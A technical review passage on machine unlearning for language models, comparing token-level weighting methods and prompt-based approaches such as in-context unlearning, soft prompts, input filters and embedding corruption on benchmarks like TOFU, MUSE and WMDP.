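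Wan and colleagues tried two kinds of assistant: a language model with 7 billion weights, and an *n-gram model*, a table of how often each token follows the few tokens before it, which took up only about 20 megabytes. Their n-gram assistants for TOFU used sequences of three tokens, so they predicted each token from the previous two. That context is too short for the running example. The only context for predicting "Lisbon" is "city of", which also appears in answers about retained authors, so neither assistant would give "Lisbon" a high probability and the difference would be small. The assistants' predictions would differ most at "Dostan", after "author Mirela". The window around "Dostan" runs from "author" to "born" and does not include the birthplace.

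The selection rule for the larger assistants on TOFU is also puzzling. Their best setting compared a model trained on all the data with one trained on the forget set, and selected tokens whose scores differed by *less* than 0.9. If the scores are probabilities, as in the paper's formula, nearly every token meets this condition, including the structural ones that both models predict well, so the result would be close to sequence-level unlearning.

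The reported gains are modest. Selective Unlearning combines gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, so the closest comparison is the same pair of losses applied to every token. On the news half of MUSE, both approaches reduced factual recall of the forget set from 0.64 to nearly zero. Recall on the retain set fell from 0.55 to 0.17 with the whole-sequence version and to 0.19 or 0.20 with Selective Unlearning. NPO with a retain loss left recall higher on the retain set, at 0.30, but also left it at 0.37 on the forget set. Wan and colleagues claim better retention than the baselines, but on this test that is true only against methods that forgot about as thoroughly.

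On TOFU, the truth-ratio score for retained authors rose from 0.39 with the whole-sequence version to 0.44 or 0.48, depending on the assistant. The scores for real authors and world facts fell, with world facts dropping from 0.73 to 0.57 or 0.62. After unlearning on MUSE, MMLU accuracy was 26% with the n-gram assistants and 19% with the larger ones. Guessing gives 25%, so neither result shows that general knowledge survived.

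The models also didn't answer forgotten questions as a retrained model would. When asked for an invented author's full name, the version with n-gram assistants wrote a string of S's. It answered a question about a German opinion poll with "said" repeated several times. Answers about retained material were fluent and often correct, which suggests that the unlearning had separated the two sets of data fairly well. But the gibberish on forgotten questions shows that choosing tokens doesn't by itself give gradient ascent a sensible stopping point.

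### Asking another model to label the words

Instead of training assistants, a developer can use an existing language model to identify the words that matter. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) does this in a framework called Targeted Information Forgetting, which divides every forget answer into *unwanted words* and *general words*. For TOFU, Zhou and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the question-answer pairs and instructed it to mark the words that directly answer the question, excluding the author's name unless the question asks for it. In the Dostan answer, it should mark only "Lisbon".

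The labels were fairly stable. On TOFU's 1% split, three runs with the same instructions chose sets of words that overlapped by 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. The labelling took a few minutes, but it requires handing over the material that someone wants removed. Yüce and colleagues object that labels from a large language model may be costly at scale and create new privacy risks.

The Harry Potter text in MUSE was too long for ChatGPT-4o, so for that benchmark Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in missing words. They hid each word in turn and counted it as general if DistilBERT predicted it correctly. DistilBERT would probably predict the "of" in "city of Lisbon" but not "Lisbon". But it might also fail to predict a harmless word such as "life", because the test measures how predictable a word is, not whether it is secret.

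Labelling the unwanted words was not enough to preserve model utility under NPO. On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B, NPO without a retain loss reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues applied it only to the unwanted words, utility still fell to 0.21. They found that prediction loss on the general words rose during unlearning, even though the forget loss did not penalise those words. Lowering the probability of "Lisbon" evidently changes weights that the surrounding words also depend on.

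They made two further changes. One is a *preservation loss*, the ordinary prediction loss on the general words of the forget answers, so the model keeps practising "was born in the city of" while it loses "Lisbon". This could help where no retain set shares the forget set's phrasing. The other change replaces NPO with a loss on the logits of the unwanted words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i \in U}\left(s_i^{\text{ref}} - s_i\right)\right)\right]$$

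where $U$ is the set of $K$ unwanted tokens in the answer, $s_i$ is the current logit of the token at position $i$, and $s_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its logit before unlearning. Like NPO, this is a saturated loss.

The loss uses logits because a token's probability depends on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. To bring "Lisbon" from 0.9 down to 0.002, training can lower its logit by 8.4 or raise every other logit by 8.4. Both reduce the NPO loss equally, although the second changes far more of the model's output. Only the first reduces the logit loss. However, lowering all the logits by the same amount would also reduce the logit loss, while leaving every probability unchanged. The forget quality that Zhou and colleagues measured suggests that training did not rely on this.

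Together the two changes make up *Targeted Preference Optimization* (TPO). The results on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Method | Forget quality, no retain loss | Model utility, no retain loss | Forget quality, with retain loss | Model utility, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on every token | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NPO on unwanted words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
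| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

TPO has a large advantage without a retain loss. When a retain loss was added, applying NPO only to selected words left its utility at 0.56 but raised its forget quality from 0.22 to 0.79. That improvement may be partly due to a weak baseline. Fan and colleagues had already reached 0.79 on the same split with NPO on every token and a retain loss, though they started from a different copy of the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ for TPO on each model and split but kept it at 0.1 for NPO, although the best value can vary a good deal.

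Some of the clearest support for acting only on the content tokens comes from gradient ascent. Without a retain loss, it reduced Llama-2-7B's utility to zero when it acted on every token, but only to 0.57 when it acted on just the unwanted words. Forget quality stayed near zero in both cases. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, restricting gradient ascent to the unwanted words raised utility only from 0.00 to 0.01. On the same model, restricting NPO with a retain loss in this way raised forget quality from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44. The benefit of selecting words therefore depends on the model and the loss used.

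TPO had more difficulty with longer texts. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, TPO with a retain loss lowered the model's score on knowledge it was meant to retain from 69 to 40. SimNPO, which acts on whole sequences, lowered that score only to 53 and removed slightly more of the novels' facts. On the news half, TPO came much closer than the other methods to the retrained model on the test for traces of training data, but it reduced the model's factual recall of the articles it was meant to forget only from 64 to 55, while the retrained model scored 32. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit benchmarks such as WMDP, where the knowledge may lie in how words combine across a text rather than in particular words.

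### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou's method, *TokenUnlearn*, needs neither an assistant nor a labeller. It runs the model on each forget example twice, once as written and once with the nouns in the question masked, and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token shifts:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) - \log p_\theta(a_i \mid \tilde q, a_{<i})\right|$$

where $\tilde q$ is the masked question. The idea is that a token carrying a fact about Dostan should become much less likely when the model can't see whom the question concerns, while "of" should hardly change. If masking the name reduced "Lisbon" from 0.9 to 0.002, the shift would be 6.1.

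In the running example, though, the answer repeats the name before it gives the birthplace. Masking the question leaves "The author Mirela Dostan was born in the city of" in place, so the model can still predict "Lisbon". The largest shift would probably be on "Mirela", which the model had been copying from the question. The test should work better on short answers that don't restate the question. For WMDP, which has documents and no questions, Wu and Zhou mask the noun phrases in the passages.

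TokenUnlearn combines this shift with the *entropy* of the model's prediction at each position, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Wu and Zhou rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, then weight the shift at 70% and the entropy at 30%. Entropy is meant to catch facts that the model learned only weakly, but it can also be high when the model is unsure which adjective comes next. Yüce and colleagues show an example in which entropy alone favours words such as "respectable" and "both".

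The scores set the weights in one of two ways. *Hard selection* gives a weight of 1 to the highest-scoring tokens, 20% of them by default, and 0 to the rest. In a 20-token answer, it selects four tokens, so even a perfect ranking would include three structural tokens along with "Lisbon". *Soft weighting* penalises every token but gives more weight to those with higher scores. With Wu and Zhou's settings, if "Lisbon" had the highest possible score and the other 19 tokens the lowest, "Lisbon" would get only 28% of the weight and the structural tokens would share the other 72%.

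### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou also give a theoretical reason to expect selection to help. They suppose that some directions in the space of weights remove the target knowledge, and that movement in any direction at right angles to these mainly harms what the model should keep. Call the first set of directions $\mathcal{U}$. A gradient $g$ then has a useful part $P_{\mathcal{U}}\,g$ and a harmful part $P_{\perp}\,g$, and its signal-to-noise ratio is

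$$\text{SNR}(g) = \frac{\|P_{\mathcal{U}}\,g\|^2}{\|P_{\perp}\,g\|^2}$$

Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens, of which $K$ carry the knowledge. The theory assumes that the average gradient of each of these $K$ tokens lies entirely within $\mathcal{U}$ and that the average gradient of every other token lies entirely outside it. Dropping the other tokens then removes noise and leaves the signal intact. If the dropped tokens caused most of the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of order $T/K$. This factor would be about 20 for the Dostan answer, which has one critical token among 20, and closer to 5 with TokenUnlearn's default of four selected tokens.

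The argument assumes much of what it needs to show, namely that the gradients of structural tokens contribute nothing to forgetting and that those of forget-specific tokens do no harm elsewhere. Sequence-level and token-level researchers disagree about exactly these claims. Zhou and colleagues' experiment counts against the second. When they penalised only the unwanted words, the model also got worse at the general words, so the gradients of the unwanted words did do harm elsewhere.

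The derivation also has a gap, because it uses the ratio of two upper bounds on the noise, one with selection and one without, as a minimum for the actual improvement. The ratio doesn't establish that minimum, since the actual noise may be far below either bound. The argument gives a plausible reason to try selection, but the evidence for TokenUnlearn has to come from its experiments.

### Results on three models

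Wu and Zhou tested TokenUnlearn on TOFU's 10% split with Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights), Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B. They combined it with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and *weighted gradient ascent* (WGA), a saturated loss that multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of its probability. For each combination they measured extraction strength on the forget and retain sets, model utility and forget quality. They also tested the two larger models on WMDP, using MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat answers, to check general ability.

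Hard selection did better than the matching sequence-level method in all 80 comparisons in the two results tables. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, switching to hard selection lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised it on the retain set from 0.47 to 0.66. Model utility rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. With WGA on Qwen-3-8B, the switch lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.11 to 0.07 and raised it on the retain set from 0.58 to 0.69.

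On WMDP, selection did more to protect general knowledge than to remove dangerous knowledge. With RMU on Qwen-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 66.3% to 57.5% in the sequence-level version, but only to 62.3% with hard selection. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions was almost the same in both versions, at 42.4% and 42.0% respectively. Across all the losses and both models, hard selection lowered biosecurity accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points more than the sequence-level version, and the lowest accuracy was still about 33%, well above chance. This fits Zhou and colleagues' doubt that individual tokens carry this kind of knowledge.

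Soft weighting did worse than the sequence-level version in 9 of the 80 comparisons, although Wu and Zhou claim consistent improvements for token-level methods as a whole. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, soft-weighted NPO had a model utility of 0.554, against 0.601 for plain NPO. On WMDP with the same model, soft-weighted WGA had an MMLU accuracy of 51.6%, against 53.2% for plain WGA. Some of the other seven differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, and the tables don't include error ranges, so it is unclear whether gaps that small are meaningful.

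Wu and Zhou also varied the share of tokens selected, using WGA on TOFU. A share of 20% gave the best balance. At 10%, the method missed too much of the knowledge. At 60%, extraction strength was about 0.63 on the retain set and 0.13 on the forget set. The text and the figure caption name different models for this test, but the values fit Llama-2-7B, on which plain WGA scored 0.64 and 0.13. Leaving out the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens therefore brought no benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because its bound on the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of tokens dropped.

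Hard selection also changes the size of the update, which further complicates the comparison. In the Dostan answer, keeping "Lisbon" and three structural tokens reduces the total push at the start from 1.05 to 0.25, while the weight of the retain loss stays at 0.1. Soft weights also shrink the forget loss unless the training code rescales it, because they add up to 1 for each answer, whereas the sequence-level weights for a 20-token answer add up to 20. Wu and Zhou acknowledge the change for hard selection and call it intentional.

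A weaker forget loss could explain some of the better retention, whichever tokens were chosen, but it is less likely to explain why forgetting also improved. Running the same loss on a random 20% of tokens would separate the effect of the weaker loss from the effect of token choice. Wu and Zhou also did not test whether an attacker could recover the removed knowledge through further training or adversarial questions, and they warn that traces may remain because the method acts on so few tokens.

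### Learning the weights during unlearning

Assistants, labels and masking all estimate a token's importance by some means other than the unlearning objective itself. Yüce and colleagues instead use the conflict between the forget loss and the retain loss. A token is forget-specific, on their definition, if a model can forget it without getting worse on the retain set. For any set $A$ of tokens in the forget examples, they define the *retain conflict* as

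$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\left[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A}\left(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\right)\right]$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss on a token. The quantity in brackets adds up how far a model falls short of perfect retention and how far it falls short of fully forgetting the tokens in $A$. The conflict is the smallest total that any setting of the weights can achieve.

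The conflict should be close to zero for "Lisbon", because a model can describe all the retained authors correctly without knowing where Dostan was born. It should be large for the "of" in "city of", because a model that stopped writing "of" there would probably also get worse at the retained answers that use the phrase.

Computing this directly would mean solving a separate training problem for every token. Yüce and colleagues prove that a single joint problem gives the same answer under certain conditions. Suppose the forget set has $N$ tokens, and training may choose both the model's weights and which $\rho N$ tokens to penalise. Suppose also that the tokens divide into a forget-specific set $F$ and a structural set $S$ such that

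$$\kappa(F) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa(\{i\}) \ge \varepsilon + \delta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

for some $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$. In other words, a model can forget all of $F$ together at little cost, while forgetting even one structural token costs more. The theorem then says that the best joint solution selects only tokens from $F$, provided that $\rho N$ is no larger than the size of $F$. If the two are equal, it selects exactly $F$.

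In the proof, any set $A$ of $\rho N$ tokens has a lowest achievable joint loss of $R^* + \rho N \ell_{\min} + \kappa(A)$. The first two terms are the same for all sets of that size, so the best solution is the one with the least conflict, $\kappa(A)$. Because adding tokens to a set never reduces its conflict, a set drawn entirely from $F$ has a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, and any set containing a structural token has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$.

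The separation condition is strong because it assumes that retain conflict identifies structural tokens perfectly. Whether it holds also depends on the retain set. The Dostan answer ends with "and that is where her life began", which reveals nothing. If no retained text contains anything similar, a model could lose the phrase without raising the retain loss, and the test would classify it as forget-specific. The theorem also requires a global minimum, which training a large network doesn't guarantee, and the right value of $\rho$, which a developer has to guess. Yüce and colleagues concede that the clean division may hold only approximately in natural language.

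The practical method, *Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning* (ATWU), computes each token's weight from the model's hidden activation $h_i$ at that token, as $w_i = \sigma(v \cdot h_i)$, with a single vector $v$ for the whole forget set. Training starts with $v = 0$, so every token has a weight of 0.5. It then alternates between updating the model with the weights fixed and updating $v$ with the model fixed. One penalty keeps the average weight near $\rho$, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

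When the model is fixed, the retain loss doesn't change with $v$, so the conflict can only affect the token weights indirectly. ATWU uses a saturated loss of the form $p^\beta \log p$, whose minimum, $-1/(e\beta)$, is at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.16$, the minimum is about $-2.3$, at a $p$ of about 0.002, the level of the hypothetical retrained model. If the retain loss has kept "of" at 0.95, the forget loss on "of" is only about $-0.05$. Moving weight from "of" to "Lisbon" therefore reduces the total loss, so the weights shift towards tokens that the model has been able to forget. The full method also puts the weight into the exponent, which softens the updates for tokens with middling scores, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

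The learned scorer seems to generalize beyond its training data. After training on invented authors, it gave high scores to "Michael", "Phelps" and "swimming" in an answer about a real Olympic athlete, and low scores to most of the words around them. Its token rankings also matched Zhou and colleagues' ChatGPT labels more closely than those of the other signals did. Its advantage was smaller on TOFU's smallest splits, possibly because very small forget sets give it too little to learn from.

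### Giving a token a new target

A developer can also train the model towards a different prediction at a position, instead of penalising its current one. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an early attempt to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model this way. According to Yüce and colleagues, the method infers which tokens matter by comparing the predictions of differently trained models, as Selective Unlearning does. UNDIAL (Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains the model towards its own output probabilities, adjusted to make the memorised token less likely. A variant does this only for nouns, which a grammatical parser identifies.

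In the Dostan answer, a method of this kind might take the probabilities after "the city of", reduce "Lisbon" from 0.9 to 0.002, and share the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a definite endpoint, and other cities become the likely continuations, much as in a retrained model. For tokens such as "born" and "of", the target can keep the original probabilities. Choosing a good target is still hard, because a developer without a retrained model doesn't know what probabilities it would give. Picking out nouns is also crude, because it would include "author", "city" and "life" as well as "Lisbon".

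### The same word in another context

The most recent objection to token-level unlearning comes from Chen, Ye and colleagues. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026), they point out that a word can be sensitive in one context and harmless in another, and argue that fixed penalties on a token may suppress it in both. For example, a model that forgets Dostan was born in Lisbon should still know that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal.

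The token-weighted loss penalises "Lisbon" only when it follows a question about Dostan and the preceding words of the answer. But the resulting change in the weights may spread to other contexts, since training can make "Lisbon" less likely everywhere more easily than it can break one association. A retain set that mentions Lisbon would counteract this, but a developer may not think to include every harmless use of every penalised word.

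Chen and colleagues propose changing *attention*, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when generating the next one. Their method, ADU, looks for positions just before a change of subject where the model draws on sensitive tokens further back. It records these connections in the original model, then trains small added modules to weaken them while preserving the short-range attention that supports grammar.

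On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, ADU reduced biosecurity accuracy from 71.9% to 27.3% and MMLU accuracy from 68.2% to 62.8%. MET, one of the token-level methods in the comparison, reduced them to 34.6% and 52.2%. These scores favour ADU, but they don't settle the objection that prompted the method, because MMLU doesn't test whether a model can still use the penalised words in harmless contexts.

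## The case for leaving the weights alone

Zhou and colleagues found that even a loss on selected words can harm the words around them, so some researchers would rather not retrain the model at all. In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that each extra round of gradient steps blurs the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Prompt-based unlearning avoids those steps and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model answers exactly as before unless the method intervenes on a query.

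Advocates also note that a company renting a model from another firm usually can't change its weights but can change the prompt. They add that setting up a prompt often takes few resources, and that the developer can undo the unlearning by removing the prompt.

Prompt-based unlearning also has a more modest goal. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) aim for "weak unlearning", in which the model's outputs resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set, but its weights need not. They check the outputs separately on the forget set, the retain set and general questions.

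The methods differ most in how many queries they alter. Some add material to every query, so they can affect any answer. Others use a gate and alter only the queries it flags.

### Relabelled examples in the prompt

The earliest of these methods is *in-context unlearning* (ICUL), which Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, designed for models that sort texts into classes. It relies on the fact that a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews, and someone wants a positive review removed from its training data. ICUL builds the prompt in three steps:

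1. It puts the review at the start of the prompt with a different label, in this case "negative".
2. It adds a few other training reviews with their correct labels, usually two to six.
3. It adds the review that the user wants classified, and the model predicts the next token.

The false label lowers the model's confidence on the review it is meant to forget, and the correct examples keep the false label from having too strong an effect. For question answering, ICUL replaces the answer with a random one from the dataset, so the prompt might pair the question about Dostan's birthplace with another author's profession.

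Pawelczyk and colleagues judged success by a *membership inference* test, in which an attacker uses the model's loss on a review to guess whether the model trained on the review and then unlearned it, or never saw it. To calibrate the test, they trained ten more models, some with the forget set and some without. They then measured the share of unlearned reviews that the attacker correctly identified while mislabeling only 1% of the unseen ones. Random guessing would identify 1%, so that is the ideal score.

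These experiments, from 2023, used small models, mainly Bloom with 1.1 billion weights. The data were 25,000-example samples of film reviews (SST-2), Amazon reviews, news articles (AG-News) and question-answer pairs (SQuAD), and each test deleted between 1 and 20 examples. ICUL gave the attacker less information than plain gradient ascent, a weak baseline, in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent was more accurate on unseen examples after few deletions, but at 20 deletions its accuracy dropped sharply while ICUL's stayed about the same.

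Further tests on the film reviews showed that each part of the prompt matters. Giving the forget example its correct label didn't work, and relabelling a random review instead of the targeted one worked less well. With only two correct examples, the false label overcorrected so much that the attacker did better than if the developer had done nothing.

The results on SQuAD were less encouraging. With ten deletions, the attacker's success rate, already low at 2.5%, fell to 1.4%, but the model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

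*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this work mainly tested classification, not knowledge, and that making a model give wrong outputs isn't forgetting. The first objection is sound, because a model can classify a review without remembering it, and SQuAD's questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Neither task shows whether ICUL can make a model forget where Dostan was born. The second objection seems too strong, because Pawelczyk and colleagues were trying to match the confidence of a model that had never seen the example, not to make the unlearned model answer wrongly.

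More awkwardly, the prompt contains the examples someone asked to have removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct the prompt from the model's outputs and so recover personal data.

### A fixed instruction

A developer can also tell the model what not to discuss. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put a short instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books and not to mention that it had unlearned anything. This requires no forget set or training, but it depends on how well the model follows instructions.

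The instruction can also affect answers to questions unrelated to Harry Potter. Adding it, without changing the weights, lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing.

### A trained soft prompt

A developer can also find the instruction by training instead of writing it in words. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. A *soft prompt* is a set of extra embeddings that the developer places before those of the query. These extra embeddings needn't correspond to real words, so training can adjust them freely.

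Bhaila, Van and Wu (2025), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this idea in a method called SPUL. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the soft prompt $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The forget loss pushes the model to answer forget examples with a generic word such as "unknown" or "neutral". The retain loss pushes it to answer retain examples correctly, and the KL term keeps its output probabilities on those examples close to what they would be without the soft prompt. The trained soft prompt, about 30 embeddings, goes in front of every query, so it has to produce "unknown" for some queries and leave the answers to others unchanged.

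Bhaila and colleagues tested SPUL on Llama-2-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on each dataset. For the film reviews, the forget set was the 1,425 training reviews that mentioned certain people. For the Yelp reviews, it was 5,081 reviews with similar content. A third test used WMDP's biosecurity questions as the forget set and combined them with ordinary science questions from the SciQ dataset. The results on held-out examples were as follows.

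| Dataset | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.1% | 16.1% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.8% | 60.2% | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| WMDP and SciQ | 62.7% | 3.2% | 91.8% | 89.7% |

On the film reviews, SPUL did much more than remove the influence of 1,425 reviews. Before unlearning, the model labelled 96% of the held-out reviews correctly without having trained on them, because it had learned to recognise praise. A model retrained without the forget set, which is the standard for unlearning, would presumably do nearly as well. SPUL cut the figure to 16%, so the model usually failed to label reviews about the chosen people correctly, even ones it had never seen. The 3.2% on WMDP is also too low, since guessing would give about 25%. NPO with a retain loss scored even lower on both datasets.

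Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee unchanged performance, since SPUL's accuracy on the retained Yelp reviews fell by almost nine points. NPO did better on those reviews, scoring 96.4% with about the same forgetting. After unlearning WMDP, SPUL did better on ARC-Challenge, a general science exam, scoring 62.0% against 29.2% for NPO and 61.7% for the model before unlearning. Bhaila and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may not mean much.

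### A prefix for each query

A fixed prompt has to suit every query. In *CAP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights, to read each query and write a short prefix for it. The model whose knowledge they want to suppress stays frozen.

Prefixes consist of ordinary tokens, so training can't adjust them gradually as it adjusts a soft prompt. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the small model tries out prefixes and learns from a score. For each training query, it writes several prefixes meant to make the large model forget and several meant to make it answer normally. The large model, Llama-2-7B during training, answers the query with each prefix in front of it. The score for the prefixes is

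$$R = \lambda_{\text{VIB}}R_{\text{VIB}} + \lambda_{\text{label}}R_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{len}}R_{\text{len}}$$

The first term comes from information theory. It is meant to make the forgetting answers carry as little information as possible about the correct answer, and the normal answers as much as possible. Nobody can compute those quantities directly, so Wang and colleagues approximate them with distances between text embeddings. A forgetting answer scores well if it is far in meaning from the correct answer and close to the question. In the Dostan example, "I'm not sure where she was born" would score better than "Lisbon". The second term rewards wrong answers to forget queries and right answers to retain queries, and the third rewards prefixes close to a chosen length.

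The training algorithm is a version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update can move a model. Ordinary PPO can converge too early on one style of prefix, so CAP keeps four earlier versions of the small model and penalises the current one only for its distance from the nearest. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, accuracy was 24.8% with this change and 27.8% with ordinary PPO. Accuracy rose to 35.1% when the small model wrote one pair of prefixes per training query instead of three. A limit of 16 tokens per prefix worked better than 8 and about as well as 32.

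In use, the small model writes several candidate prefixes, and the large model is then instructed to choose the most suitable one, or adjust it slightly, before answering. CAP has no separate gate, so the small model has to learn from the query whether to encourage forgetting. If it does so wrongly on an ordinary question, the user gets a worse answer. CAP's great advantage is that it works entirely through text, so it can be used on closed models. Wang and colleagues applied it to models such as GPT-4.1, where biosecurity accuracy fell from 88.8% to 35.9%.

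### What a gate saves

A gate limits the damage to the queries it flags by mistake. Let $f$ be the gate's *false-positive rate*, the share of ordinary queries that it wrongly flags, and let $d$ be the average loss in performance on those queries. Then

$$\text{collateral loss} = f \times d$$

If the gate flags 2% of ordinary queries and performance on those falls by 60 points, the average collateral loss across all ordinary queries is 1.2 points. Without a gate, every query gets the prompt ($f = 1$), so a prompt that lowers performance by only 5 points would do about four times as much damage. With the same 2% gate, the 39-point loss on HellaSwag from the Harry Potter instruction would shrink to about 0.8 points.

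The gate can also miss queries it should flag, and the model then answers them as well as before. If the model originally answered 90% of questions about Dostan correctly and the gate misses 5% of them, users still get the right answer to at least 4.5% of those questions. A developer can make the gate more sensitive, but it will usually flag more ordinary queries too.

A small average loss can include a large loss on one topic. Suppose 4% of ordinary queries concern harmless biology, and the gate flags half of these and nothing else. The false-positive rate is still 2% and the average loss is still 1.2 points, but the average loss on the biology queries is 30 points. Most flagged queries may also be unrelated to the forget set. If one query in a thousand concerns the forget set, a gate with a 2% false-positive rate wrongly flags about 20 queries for each one it should catch.

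### Input and output filters

The simplest gated methods are filters. An *input filter* checks the question before it reaches the model. For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to classify whether a question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If it wouldn't, they instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Questions about history or cookery would also fail this test, so they first checked whether the question concerned biology or computer science at all.

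An *output filter* checks the model's answer before the user sees it. For TOFU, the filter checked for information about any of the forgotten authors, and the system refused to answer if there was any. Thaker and colleagues tried language models, a trained classifier and a plain search for the authors' names as filters. An output filter doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because an answer that is a single letter contains nothing to check.

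When the classifier wrongly flags a retained question, the system refuses and the whole answer is lost, so the collateral loss equals the classifier's false-positive rate. On TOFU's 10% split, the system with the trained classifier answered 93% of retained questions correctly. If the classifier caused all the errors, both rates were 7%.

### Corrupting the embeddings of flagged queries

A refusal differs from what a retrained model would write, since a retrained model has no reason to treat Dostan's name as special. Liu and colleagues therefore designed *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (ECO) to get an uninformed answer from the original model. It works as follows:

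1. A small classifier estimates the probability that a query concerns the forget set.
2. If the probability is below a threshold, the query goes to the model unchanged.
3. Otherwise, ECO converts the query into embeddings and alters them, for instance by adding random noise.
4. The model answers the altered query with its original weights.

Liu and colleagues found that they needed to alter only the first number in each token's embedding. The user still sees an answer, but the model generates it from a garbled version of the question.

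ECO sets its threshold in one of two ways. The first is to pick the value that makes the fewest mistakes on a separate set of queries. The second is *conformal prediction*, which starts from an error rate that the developer chooses. For each of, say, 100 test queries, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. With an error rate of 5%, the cutoff is the 96th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.8, ECO alters any query to which the classifier gives at least a 20% chance of concerning the forget set.

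The strength of the corruption, $\sigma$, is a single number. Too little noise leaves the answer intact, and too much could produce text that a retrained model wouldn't write. Liu and colleagues measure the distance $D(\sigma)$ between the model's scores on corrupted queries and the scores they would expect from the retrained model. For multiple-choice questions, they can use the score expected from guessing. They then try a slightly larger and a slightly smaller $\sigma$ and move towards the better one:

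$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{D(\sigma_k + \mu) - D(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This needs only the model's scores at two settings, so no gradients pass through the model.

In 2024 tests on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat, forget quality was close to 1 on all three splits when ECO set the altered numbers to zero, and model utility didn't fall. On WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned the noise on Zephyr-7B using 100 synthetic questions. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 24.7% on biosecurity, from 48.3% to 26.5% on chemistry and from 43.1% to 24.4% on cybersecurity, all close to guessing, while MMLU stayed at 58.9%. The same noise setting also worked on other models, including DeepSeek-V2-Chat with 236 billion weights, where biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.5% to 23.2% and MMLU again didn't change.

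ECO also worked for copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B on the first Harry Potter book and on BBC news articles, then measured how much more its output resembled the originals than that of a model never trained on them. ECO reduced this gap from 74.7 to 2.1 for the book and from 71.2 to 1.5 for the news articles, with no loss of general performance.

If the gate flags no ordinary queries, the model receives the same text for them as before, so its scores on them don't change. Liu and colleagues report that their TOFU gate had no false positives. But TOFU was an easy test, because they trained the classifier on the whole forget set and nearly all the questions name the author they concern. The WMDP result is more impressive because they trained that gate only on synthetic questions.

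### Blocking words during generation

GUARD, by Deng and colleagues, gives the model the original question but prevents it from writing the secret. The gate averages the target model's second-to-last-layer activations over the query's tokens, and a small neural network uses the average to classify whether the query concerns the forget set. If it does, GUARD finds the best-matching answer in the forget set and extracts the phrases that the model must not write. For a question about Dostan's birthplace, the forbidden phrase would be "Lisbon".

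The model then writes its answer by *beam search*, which develops several partial answers at once and keeps the best ones after each token. GUARD ranks each possible continuation by

$$C = -\log p(t_{n+1} \mid t_{1:n}) + P_{\text{token}} + P_{\text{meaning}}$$

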